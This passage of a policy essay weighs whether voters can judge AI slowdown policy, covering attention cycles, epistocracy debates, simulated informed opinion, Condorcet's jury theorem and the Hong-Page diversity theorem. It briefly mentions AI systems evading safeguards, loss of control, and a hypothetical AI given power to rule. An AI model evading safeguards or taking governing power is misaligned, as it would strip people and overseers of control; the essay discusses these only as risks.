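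The public would therefore keep hearing about jobs, children and electricity bills, which already interest it most, and hear less about loss of control, the danger that most needs explaining. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right. If people respond only once a danger becomes real, they would learn most about AI catastrophe from the events that a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

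But the slowdown would itself be news, because companies would lobby to end it and politicians who expect China to gain from it would campaign against it. If Hayes is right about why coverage lasts, a bitterly contested slowdown would hold attention better than one that both parties accepted. Congress could also help sustain coverage by imposing a two-year pause that needed a vote to renew it. Journalists would then have a reason to return to the subject as the deadline approached, even if no AI system had misbehaved.

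Much of that coverage would be about cost, as Downs's theory predicts. People are already arguing about the economics of data centres. The Cato Institute warns that American towns may lose the economic benefits to other countries, and points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. CBS News found earlier in 2026 that more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than thought it would be bad. A slowdown in AI development would be harder to defend on economic grounds. After a year without a serious AI incident, people would see what the slowdown had cost, and many would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

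Downs himself was less gloomy, and expected a problem to keep some attention after its peak, partly because the institutions set up to address it remain. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the "War on Poverty" in the 1960s, which still existed in 1972 after interest in poverty had faded. Congress replaced it in the mid-1970s and closed its successor in 1981, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, survived in other departments.

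The history of environmental opinion is more encouraging for advocates of a slowdown. Interest in pollution dropped after 1970, but by then Congress was passing strong laws, and people's concern kept growing for years without the excitement of Earth Day. In 1977, 68% of Americans said protecting the environment was more important than keeping prices and taxes low, up from 60% two years before. The public could stay steadily concerned about AI in the same way, even if few people ever call it the country's top problem. However, these polls measured concern and willingness to pay, not whether people knew more about pollution in 1977 than in 1970.

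Institutions that outlast public interest help only if they deal with the right problem. So far the peak of interest in 2026 has mostly produced local rules about data centres. A county that must approve new data centres will still be examining their noise and water use in ten years, and will have no reason to check whether an AI system can evade its safeguards. Congress and the states may go further. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions, and some Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress, have called for hearings or restrictions. If Congress or the states want a body that watches for loss of control over AI, Peters and Hogwood's point about timing suggests creating it while the public is still alarmed, before attention shifts to the cost of a slowdown.

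## Proposals to give the better informed more power

A body that kept watching for loss of control over AI after the public lost interest would need specialists, whose knowledge would give them power. Legislatures already set up many bodies that give specialists power in this way. As long as elected representatives can overrule the specialists, rewrite their instructions or close the body, this is delegation, and voters keep final authority through the people they elect.

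Epistocracy weakens or removes that last word by legally giving more political power to people who know more. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, calls unelected bodies that answer to elected ones a border case, which some people will count as democratic and others as epistocratic. Delegation seems the better word, because voters can still change such bodies. The Federal Reserve sets American interest rates without asking Congress, but Congress created it by law and could abolish it the same way. An agency that licensed powerful AI models would have the same standing, unlike a council of experts whose decisions no elected body could reverse.

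A critic who thinks voters will never learn enough about AI could therefore support delegating decisions to experts without supporting epistocracy. To justify epistocracy, the critic would also have to argue that voters, or politicians who want their votes, would overrule the experts when they shouldn't.

### The main designs

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, wanted every citizen to have a vote and highly educated citizens to have several. Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, finds two motives for this. Mill feared that the most numerous class could pass laws in its own favour without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

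The effect of giving educated people extra votes depends on how many they get. If a third of adults have degrees and each graduate casts three votes, graduates cast 60% of the total and can outvote everybody else. Britain had a mild version until 1948, when Parliament abolished the second vote that university graduates could cast. A degree is a crude measure of knowledge about AI. About half of the college graduates who took Pew's 2023 quiz failed to pick the correct description of how a language model produces its answers.

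A voter examination tests knowledge directly. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, would give the vote only to citizens who can show that they are competent. Méndez (2021), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, reports that Brennan has in mind something like a driving test, with questions on basic social science and the candidates. Brennan argues that all democracies are already slightly epistocratic because they keep children from voting on the grounds that children are incompetent.

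Brennan later proposed a council that could veto laws but not make them. Anyone who passed a set of rigorous examinations could join, and the public could vote on which kinds of competence to examine. Vandamme thinks this more plausible than taking away people's votes. Charm doesn't help a candidate pass an examination, and nobody needs campaign money to take one. But American companies need no new law to train a bigger model, so a council that can only block laws could veto a badly drafted pause on training but couldn't order a pause itself.

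### Voting by simulated informed opinion

Another of Brennan's proposals lets everybody vote and then adjusts the result. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, calls it "rule by simulated oracle". It works like this:

1. Everyone states their preferences, takes a test of political knowledge and gives their age, sex, race, income and so on.
2. Statisticians fit a regression, which is an equation that estimates how preferences vary with knowledge and with demographics.
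3. They enter the top test score for every person, leave the person's demographics as they are, and calculate the preference that the equation predicts.
4. They average the predictions over the whole population, and the average counts as the public's decision.

In its simplest form, with one demographic trait, the equation is

support = a + b × K + c × D + d × K × D

K is the test score and D is the trait, for example 0 for people under 50 and 1 for everyone else. The last term matters because knowledge may go with a bigger change of opinion in one group than in another. (For yes-or-no questions, statisticians usually fit a curve that keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.)

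Suppose a measure to pause AI development goes to a vote. Half the population is under 50, the average score in both age groups is 5 out of 10, and the regression gives a = 40, b = 1, c = −10 and d = 3.

| Group | Support at the average score of 5 | Predicted support at the top score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 45% | 50% |
| 50 and over | 50% | 70% |
| Everyone | 47.5% | 60% |

The measure narrowly loses an ordinary vote but comfortably wins the simulated one. Everyone still has a vote, and each age group counts in proportion to its size, but the highest scorers in each group in effect decide how the whole group is counted. If very few people under 50 score 10, the prediction for half the population depends on those few people or on extrapolating beyond the data.

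Political scientists developed the method to study opinion, not to govern. Larry Bartels applied it to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). He estimated that sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, than they would have done with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus applied it to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). His simulated public was more progressive than the real one on social issues such as abortion, and more conservative about how much government should do. It was also more willing to be involved abroad but slightly less supportive of using military force. These shifts didn't all favor one party, which counts against the suspicion that "informed" just means "left-wing" or "right-wing".

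Martin Gilens, in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), found that the general political knowledge these studies measure, such as knowing who holds which office, doesn't capture the effect of facts about the policy in question. In experiments, he also gave randomly chosen people one relevant fact, for example that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget. The fact changed people's opinions, most of all among those who already knew a lot about politics.

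Gilens's experiments support the idea behind simulated opinion by showing that information can change preferences. They also provide better evidence than the regression. People who know more about politics differ from others in ways that no questionnaire fully covers, such as how interested they are and whom they talk to, and the regression attributes all of the leftover difference to knowledge. When Field surveyed AI specialists, those who knew safety concepts were more worried about AI, but giving participants a short passage to read produced no clear change. A regression on the survey answers would predict that a better informed public would worry more, but the effect of the passage gives little reason to expect that.

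Whoever writes the test could also strongly influence the result. In the Bryson Gillette poll, which tested whether people knew that AI can deceive them, those who knew more were more worried. But Field's most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A simulated informed public might therefore be calmer than the real one if the test covered machine-learning facts, and more frightened if it covered safety research.

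A simulation also would not supply the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. Even if it estimated that people would say yes after studying the issue, they would not yet have agreed to anything.

### Brennan's argument from the right to competent decisions

To justify taking power from some citizens, Brennan compares an electorate with a jury. He imagines one jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway, one that convicts because it believes a bizarre conspiracy theory, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He thinks nobody should enforce these verdicts, even if a defendant happens to be guilty. In premises, his argument is roughly this:

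1. It is unjust to change people's lives significantly by force through decisions that incompetent or morally unreasonable people make, or that anyone makes incompetently.
2. Elections produce decisions of this kind.
3. Under universal suffrage, electorates often decide incompetently.
4. Restricting the vote to competent citizens would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

The jury cases make the principle about forced decisions hard to deny. Brennan adds the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug because a witchdoctor read its name in alphabet soup thrown into burning fat. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug is the right one. But the principle doesn't determine the remedy. When a court discovers that jurors slept through the evidence, it can order a new trial and make sure the new jurors hear the case, rather than give the verdict to people with law degrees. Informing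 the electorate, or a sample of it, would answer Brennan's complaint just as well as excluding people would, if it were feasible.

His reason for the principle is that nobody should expose others to undue risk without their consent, and this also applies outside elections. AI companies don't threaten anyone with prison, so the principle as he words it doesn't cover their decisions. But if they impose a serious risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, those people have much the same complaint as the patient.

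Brennan admits that good voting sometimes produces bad policy and that bad voting sometimes produces good policy, but he holds that a worse electorate tends to get worse candidates and worse laws. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2023) casts doubt on this link with formal models in which politicians adjust to what voters know, and better-informed voters sometimes end up with worse government. For instance, an official whom voters already know to be capable may see less need to work hard to prove it.

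The claim that electorates decide incompetently needs an agreed standard of competence, and the philosopher Julian Reiss objects that none exists. He argues that social scientists dispute nearly everything, including the benefits of free trade, so nobody can say which voters know the relevant facts. Gibbons (2021) replies in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy* that voters also need basic political facts that experts don't dispute, such as who their senators are, what the candidates propose and how the government spends its money. Even if every finding in social science is controversial, which Gibbons is willing to grant, a "minimal epistocracy" could give more power to people who know these basic facts.

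This reply succeeds against Reiss, because it shows that some voters do know more than others about things that matter. But epistocrats also need to show that these voters would decide more competently. Gibbons says he leaves that open, and Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way to identify the more competent voters. The gap between being informed and deciding competently is especially wide for AI. A test could check whether voters know what a bill would do, such as ban new data centres or halt the training of new models, and someone who got that wrong might well vote against their own wishes. But a perfect score would be little evidence of whether a person could judge if a two-year pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, which experts also disagree about.

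### Who made the experts boss?

Estlund accuses epistocrats of the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to assume that knowing better than other people gives someone the right to rule them. Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* gives Brennan's own example of a nutritionist, who can't force anyone to follow a diet even if it would do them good. Brennan answers that he doesn't claim knowledge gives anyone authority, only that ignorance or unreasonableness about politics is a good reason to deny people authority over others.

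That answer avoids the fallacy, but taking votes away from some people gives more power to the rest. If half the electorate lost the vote, each remaining voter's share of power would double, and the people they ruled could no longer vote against them. Brennan says he may ask why any fellow citizen should have even a tiny share of power over him, but someone who had failed the exam could ask the same about Brennan.

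Estlund calls his other objection the demographic objection. It starts from a requirement Brennan also takes seriously, that a government should be able to justify its rules to everyone whose objections are reasonable. Estlund accepts that a better-educated population would rule more wisely. But he argues that a reasonable person can doubt that giving more votes to the educated part of an actual population would have the same effect, because educated people may share faults that cancel out what they learned. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, even after they got it, their racism could outweigh the benefits of their schooling.

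An epistocrat can try to answer the demographic objection by choosing a sample of educated people with the right mix of races, classes and sexes. Estlund replies that the sample might still have other faults that nobody can measure or has thought of. Most such suspicions are impossible to prove, but he thinks a reasonable person may hold them, given how privileged groups have used power in the past. Literacy tests, for example, once kept black citizens in the American South from voting.

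Estlund says the objection also prevents supporters of democracy from defending equal votes on the ground that an excluded group has special insight, because that group might have hidden faults too. He doesn't try to defend equal voting, and notes that he might accept the greater weight that Americans in small states already have. A Rhode Islander has about 18 times as much representation in the Senate as a New Yorker.

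Some of the likely skew is easy to measure. According to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, black and Hispanic Americans score lower on tests of political knowledge than non-Hispanic whites, and women score lower than men, partly because of unequal access to schooling and to jobs where people learn about politics. The paper also argues that an exam could make the inequality last, even without hostile laws, because once schooling brings votes, the people who have both gain a reason to leave the schools as they are.

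*Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* is Brennan's reply to the demographic objection, and it argues that the objection doesn't apply to some forms of epistocracy. Simulated informed opinion seems to be one of them, since it keeps every group at its actual size. Brennan also concedes that epistocracy probably can't be justified to all reasonable people. He still prefers it to universal suffrage because he thinks subjecting people to incompetent rule is the greater wrong. Someone who weighed the two wrongs the other way would reject epistocracy without disputing any of his facts.

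### Whether the informed would decide better

Méndez grants that many voters choose the wrong means to their own ends, but she thinks an informed electorate would lack an important kind of information. She distinguishes the content of a policy from the form it takes in practice, and holds that ordinary people know things about the form that a small, similar group of experts would not. For example, specialists might know how much a licensing system would reduce the risk from AI, but they would be less likely to know whether people would rather have slower progress in medicine or closer monitoring of how they use their computers.

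An epistocrat could answer that experts can commission surveys. Surveys help, and simulated opinion includes one, but people can answer only the questions that someone thought to ask. Vandamme adds that good decisions must be impartial as well as clever. Council members are as imperfect as anyone else, and if they never face election, one of the usual checks on favouring people like themselves is gone.

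The evidence about how informed people reason is also a problem for epistocrats. Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, argues that the people who know most about politics tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisanship corrupts political thinking. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They gave participants a 17-question test of political knowledge, which asked, for example, what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, and compared the top half with the bottom half. The top half were more likely to look for arguments on their own side, spent more time attacking arguments on the other side, and their views moved further apart.

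Gibbons replies that the experiments don't show how members of the veto council would reason, because a person who scores in the top half on a 17-question test knows far less than a council member would have to. He concedes that there is no evidence that council members would reason better, either. He also thinks that motivation causes the bias. Taber and Lodge say that less informed people are less biased because they lack the drive and ability to defend their opinions, not because they are fairer. The least informed third also held views as extreme as anyone's. Finally, Gibbons argues that a closed mind is sometimes good, if it shuts out misleading information.

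His practical answer is to choose people for rationality as well as knowledge. Testing millions of voters for fair-mindedness would cost too much, which he counts against examinations and extra votes. But a council might have only a few dozen candidates, so examiners could check whether each one can state the best case against their own position and revise an opinion when the evidence changes.

But anyone willing to sit demanding exams for the chance to veto laws probably cares a great deal about politics, and Gibbons blames the bias on strong motivation. Passing the first of his tests also wouldn't make people agree. In Rosenberg and Karger's 2023 project, AI sceptics and worriers learned to summarise each other's arguments well but still ended far apart on the chance of catastrophe. A council that admitted only fair-minded people would include both camps, so its verdict on a pause would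 depend on how many of each happened to join.

Gibbons's safest suggestion is to rely on institutions with a good record. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that independent central banks tend to go with low inflation, steady growth and fewer financial crises, though Gibbons doesn't vouch for Jones's reading of the data. Gibbons counts keeping these banks independent as epistocratic because distance from electoral politics lets their officials use their expertise more consistently. But if legislators can rewrite a bank's mandate, its success is evidence for delegation and little evidence about whether voter exams would work. Central banks also work toward a target that people can check every month. An agency that tested AI models for dangerous abilities could have similar targets for its testing, but no one publishes a comparable measure of catastrophes avoided.

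### Who would qualify to decide about AI

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so giving them more power over the subject would create a conflict of interest. Ingham and Wiens argue more generally that people chosen because they seem competent may be more likely than others to have some trait that makes them vote wrongly. A job at an AI developer, for example, gives a person both knowledge and a financial reason to want development to continue.

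Excluding employees would remove much of the conflict of interest but also much of the knowledge, especially about unreleased models. Requiring council members to sell their shares would help, although many might expect to return to the industry. Still, the conflict doesn't determine everyone's opinion, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" show.

Knowing how to build a model is also different from knowing whether to build it, just as a general may know how to fight a war without being the right person to decide whether to start one. In a response to Brennan summarized on the Volokh Conspiracy, Ilya Somin suggests that epistocracy's biggest weakness may be that nobody has the knowledge to make it work well.

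Pew's comparison of experts with the public gives some idea of how different a government of AI experts might be. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. The survey found that 56% of the public were highly concerned that AI would cause job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Only 13% of the public would trust AI to make important decisions, compared with 51% of the experts.

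Better knowledge may explain part of the gap, since experts have a clearer idea of what the systems can do. But expertise in AI doesn't extend to every question in the survey, and the experts seem wrong about one fact of ordinary life. Almost 80% of them thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, whereas 27% of adults said they did. Some adults must use AI without noticing, so the true figure is probably higher than 27%. Even so, Méndez's argument gives reason to expect this difference from a group that knows the technology better than it knows its users.

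If knowledge alone explained the gap between expert and lay opinion on AI, laypeople who knew more about AI would hold opinions closer to the experts'. The Bryson Gillette poll gives only mixed support for this, because respondents who scored high on knowledge of AI were both more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers.

Self-interest may also affect people's views of AI. Experts' careers depend on it, and they may expect to gain from it. A pollster could estimate the effect by comparing experts who own shares in AI companies with academics who don't. Members of the public aren't necessarily neutral either. A translator may worry about her income, for example, and she has more to lose from a bad decision than the researchers do.

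Values probably account for much of the gap in trust between experts and the public. Someone can believe that a program would pick the right answer and still want a person to decide. In Pew's open-ended answers, a schoolteacher worried that children would pass difficult work to AI and never feel "the struggle of what real learning is". An expert might predict the same effect and care less about it. Researchers could separate values from knowledge by giving both groups the same forecast, for instance that AI will halve the time pupils spend writing, and asking whether they would welcome it. Any remaining disagreement would be about values, on which experts have no special authority.

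Despite the gap on jobs and trust, a government of AI researchers might well choose much the same pace of AI development as the public. In the survey that Sandle describes, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, and most American adults think that AI is developing too fast. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people different questions. If the similarity holds, epistocracy would change policy mainly on matters such as jobs and schools, where the researchers' claim to know better is weakest.

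### Rule by an AI

The argument that power should go to whoever decides best might one day favor giving it to an AI. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, imagines an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI. This seems plausible for some of them, since an AI belongs to no social class and owns no shares, though it could still pick up prejudices from its training.

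Donahue's own objection is that people need the chance to build a record of meaningful moral achievement collectively as well as individually. A people that ended slavery by its own political choice has achieved something it could not have if a wise ruler had ended slavery for it. He thinks this is a reason to value democracy however good the ruler's decisions are.

The argument also applies to rule by a human elite, since most people would again be bystanders. It is harder to say how much the argument should weigh against better decisions. A population facing a disaster that only the AI could prevent might reasonably give up the achievement. The imagined case also assumes that a particular AI would use its power for people's benefit, which nobody can currently establish.

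Most Americans seem to share Donahue's conclusion, though not necessarily his reasons. In Pew's surveys, 60% of the public said that AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Wiblin wasn't sure whether they objected to officials using AI for help or only to AI having the final say. Donahue's objection is mainly a reason for humans to keep the final say. Voters who took an AI's advice and then made up their own minds could still count the decision as theirs.

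## When a crowd of poorly informed voters gets the answer right

If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large electorate can be right nearly every time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a proof of this in 1785, and people who defend democracy for the quality of its decisions still rely on it. So poor information doesn't necessarily lead to bad choices, though supporters of epistocracy assume it does, as do critics who doubt that voters will ever learn enough about AI.

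### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem has three assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern form:

1. The vote is between two options, and one of them is correct.
2. Voters are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't make it any likelier that another is.
3. Every voter has the same chance, p, of choosing correctly, and p is above one half.

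If n people vote and n is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If three voters are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, only a little better than one voter alone, but larger groups gain far more.

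| Each voter's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 57% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Adding two voters to the group changes the result only if the correct side was one vote behind and both newcomers are right, or if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. When p is 0.55, the first case is more likely than the second by 11 to 9, so each extra pair slightly improves the group's odds of being right. When p is 0.45, the odds reverse, and a large crowd is almost always wrong. When p is exactly one half, extra voters make no difference. This applies to any question whose answer is unknowable, since nobody can do better than guess.

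The theorem also bears on whether to leave a decision to experts. If an expert who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time. But a majority vote of 1,001 people who are each right 60% of the time would do better than the expert, because it would almost never be wrong, provided that the voters really are independent.

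### Voters who share a source

Independence is the assumption that real voters are least likely to meet. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but strangers who read the same misleading report will still tend to make the same mistake. Researchers have modelled this with an "opinion leader" whom each voter copies with some probability.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,001 voters follow one source, such as a popular podcast, that is right 60% of the time. The other 901 still judge independently and are right 55% of the time. When the source is right, the majority is right too. When it is wrong, its followers cast 100 votes for the wrong side. The independent voters favor the right side by only about 90 votes on average, so they outvote the followers only 37% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.37 of the time, or about 75%, compared with over 99.9% when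 everyone judged independently. If 400 people follow the source, the other 601 can't outvote them, so the majority is right only when the source is, 60% of the time.

In a very large electorate with the same accuracies, 55% for independent voters and 60% for followers of a shared source, the right answer leads among the independent voters by a tenth of their number. The source therefore decides the result once more than one voter in eleven follows it. The followers needn't be gullible or lazy, since listening to the source has made each of them more accurate. The crowd becomes less accurate because the followers all make their mistakes on the same occasions.

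The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Under their assumptions, even an infinitely large crowd is right only when the evidence its members share points toward the truth, plus half the time when that evidence points neither way. If the public evidence about an AI policy had a 70% chance of pointing the right way and a 10% chance of being neutral, a crowd of any size would have at most a 75% chance of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the original theorem's promise of near-certainty for political decisions, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to decide better.

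### The miracle of aggregation

A related argument, which economists call the miracle of aggregation, works even if most voters know nothing. The political scientist Philip Converse, who had spent much of his career showing how little voters know, argued in 1990 that their random errors cancel out. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made a similar case in *The Rational Public* (1992), a study of fifty years of American opinion on policy. They argued that public opinion as a whole was stable and meaningful, even though individuals' answers to pollsters might be unstable and partly random.

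If 990,000 of a million voters know nothing about an issue and choose by tossing a coin, their votes will split almost evenly, typically with a gap of about 1,000 either way. If the other 10,000 understand the issue and 60% of them favour one side, they give it a lead of 2,000 votes, and that side wins about 98% of the time. In an electorate of 100 million with the same proportions, it would practically never lose.

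Bryan Caplan thinks the coin-tossing assumption is false. His theory of rational irrationality predicts that voters' errors lean toward comfortable beliefs, and in *Majorities Against Utility*, Caplan (2008) argues that errors "compound rather than cancel". Even if all 10,000 informed voters in the example agreed, they would lose if the uninformed split 50.6% to 49.4% against them.

Caplan's own evidence comes from a survey that asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates the same economic questions. In *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, he reports that the public was more hostile to markets and foreigners, more worried about saving jobs and more pessimistic. These gaps remained after he allowed for the economists' own interests and ideology. Counting them as public errors assumes that the economists were right, but two other findings also count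 against the miracle of aggregation. Bartels and Althaus simulated informed opinion and found that it differed from real opinion, which would not have happened if errors had cancelled out. And the stable public opinion that impressed Page and Shapiro would also be expected if most people shared the same mistake.

Caplan concedes that a slight bias won't change a choice between two options if one is clearly better, because most voters will notice which one it is. The size of the informed group also matters. If a fifth of the electorate understood an issue and agreed about it, the rest would have to split more than 62.5% to 37.5% against them to win.

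The little evidence on AI is mixed. In the Bryson Gillette poll, the people who knew least about AI's abilities split almost evenly on whether possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Random guessing would produce roughly that split, and if they were guessing, their votes would mostly cancel out and the better informed would decide the result. But in the survey by Eom and colleagues, more people agreed than disagreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to. If that belief is false, the public's errors on the point that matters most for loss of control lean in one direction and would not cancel out.

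### Landemore, Hong and Page

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist who wants a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI, thinks that when poorly informed voters collectively get the answer right, much of the reason is the variety among them. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) defines cognitive diversity as the different ways people in a group see the world and predict what will happen in it. She argues that this diversity matters more than individual ability when people discuss a problem, and as much as ability when they only vote.

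For the second role she relies on the work of Scott Page, who studies how groups solve problems (and is not the Benjamin Page of *The Rational Public*). When people estimate a number, the following equation always holds:

(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each person's distance from the crowd's guess)²

The crowd's guess is the average of everyone's guesses. Suppose an AI model will fail 10 of 100 safety tests, and three people guess 2, 8 and 26. Their average is 12, so the crowd's squared error is 4. This equals the average individual squared error, 108, minus the diversity of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from 12, or 104. A crowd can therefore be much more accurate than its typical member if the members disagree. But spreading the guesses further apart around the same average wouldn't bring the crowd closer to the truth, because the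 average individual squared error would grow by the same amount as the diversity.

Her claim about discussion rests on a theorem that Page and Lu Hong published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Suppose there are four plans, ranked from worst to best as A, B, C and D. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but gets stuck at B. Bob can improve B to C, but gets stuck at A and C. Ann is the better problem-solver on average. But if she starts from A, she can't get past B alone, and ten copies of her would get stuck there too. With Bob's help, she reaches D.

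Landemore illustrates the idea with *Twelve Angry Men*, a film in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that changes the verdict. She also argues that nobody can predict what problems a country will face, so nobody can pick out in advance the few people whose ways of thinking it will need. She would therefore include everyone.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem does not show that diversity beats ability. The theorem assumes that the best individual sometimes fails and that someone can always improve on any plan short of the best. It follows immediately that everyone working together always succeeds, and so does better than the best individual. The theorem also doesn't compare a diverse team with a team of different experts. Thompson imagines six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by fifty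 rolls will almost certainly include all six, so it wins because it contains everybody, including the best solver. A team chosen by rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty consists of fifty copies of the best solver, who are no more useful than one.

Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation in which ten randomly chosen search programs beat the ten best. Thompson got the same result, but when she chose programs to be as different from each other as possible, they did worse than the typical random group. She attributes the random group's success to randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search. Other scholars have defended the simulation, but Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, thinks the theorem's faults remain. Romaniega changes the assumptions so that group members can block each other's suggestions,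 and proves the opposite result, that the more capable group wins.

Thompson's criticism means the theorem can't be used to prove that ordinary citizens outperform experts. It is still common sense that a group can notice what one able person misses, but experiments have to show when that happens. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more on hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. The right answer on whether to pause AI development is extremely hard to demonstrate.

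Landemore accepts that majority voting makes decisions worse when people share the same wrong views. She thinks this is unlikely in a free society, as long as voters have some grasp of the question. Her opponents dispute whether voters have that grasp of AI.

### "Should development slow?" as a jury question

A jury decides whether the defendant did it, which is a question of fact, but whether AI development should slow is partly a question of values. People who agree on how much a slowdown would lower the risk of catastrophe could still vote differently. In Hong and Page's model, everyone ranks the plans in the same order, so this disagreement can't arise.

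The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a shared moral standard could determine which answer is correct, and that ambiguity about what people are voting on is often the bigger problem in politics. Some theorists avoid the need for a shared standard by requiring only that voters judge their own interests correctly more often than not. A majority then tends to choose what serves most voters. But voters still have to judge what an AI pause would do to know whether it would serve them, and people who aren't yet born have no vote.

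Voters also don't write the options they vote on, and nobody has offered Americans a national vote on slowing AI development. If legislators offered one, the choice might be between a token delay and a badly drafted ban, and even a perfectly accurate crowd could only pick the better of the two.

With three options, the person who arranges the votes can sometimes decide the result. Suppose that a third of voters want no pause, and would take a two-year pause over a ban. Another third want the two-year pause, with a ban as their second choice. The last third want a ban, and think a two-year pause is the worst choice because companies would race to catch up afterwards. Two thirds then prefer no pause to a two-year pause, two thirds prefer a two-year pause to a ban, and two thirds prefer a ban to no pause. If the options are voted on two at a time, whichever one the organiser holds back until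 the final vote will win.

Shared sources may be the most serious difficulty. Much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the companies involved and a few investigators, including METR. People who have never met can therefore hold the same opinion because they rely on the same few accounts. When 64% of Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, the result would look the same whether each person had a 64% chance of judging the matter correctly or a few influential sources had persuaded most of them, rightly or wrongly.

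### What more time could do to a crowd

If Condorcet's conditions held even roughly, extra time for voters to learn would be very valuable, because small improvements in individual accuracy have a large effect in a big group. A majority of 10,001 voters is correct only about 2% of the time if each voter is right 49% of the time, but about 98% of the time if each is right 51% of the time. A slowdown would then only have to clear up a common misunderstanding, such as the idea that a pause would switch off existing chatbots, and so raise the average voter's accuracy from just below one half to just above it.

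But people spend extra time reading the same newspapers and talking to each other. Discussion usually improves judgment because people learn what others know, but it can also spread a confident mistake. News coverage can spread mistakes more widely. Caplan describes a cycle, identified by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which heavy coverage of a shocking but rare event makes similar events seem common. People then want more such stories, and politicians respond to the alarm. A long quiet period could lead many people to the opposite error, that there had never been any danger.

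Time would help more if it produced additional independent sources. If voters were divided equally among three unrelated sources, each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 65% of the time. With eleven sources it would be right about 75% of the time. Outside investigators who ran their own tests of AI models would count as additional sources, but ten articles about one company's report would not. Pollsters could look for independent sources by asking people where they got their opinions of AI, since agreement is much better evidence that the majority is right when people rely on unrelated sources.

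## Information shortcuts and party cues

Voters who rely on someone else's judgment can still vote as they would after weeks of study, if they choose the right person. An information shortcut is an easily learned fact, such as who supports a measure, that a voter uses in place of detailed knowledge. Shortcuts are a common reply to Downs's argument. Finding out who backs a bill on AI takes a few minutes instead of 20 hours, so even the one-cent voter, with $5.67 to gain, might do it. The best-known evidence that shortcuts can work comes from *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, by the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), which studied an election about car insurance.

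### Five ways to reform car insurance

In November 1988 Californians voted on 29 statewide measures, five of which were rival plans for car insurance. Premiums were high and rising fast, and the legislature had failed to agree on a remedy. The campaigns spent more than $80 million. None of the five plans belonged to a political party, so voters couldn't choose by party. Insurers also paid for advertising through organisations that looked like consumer groups.

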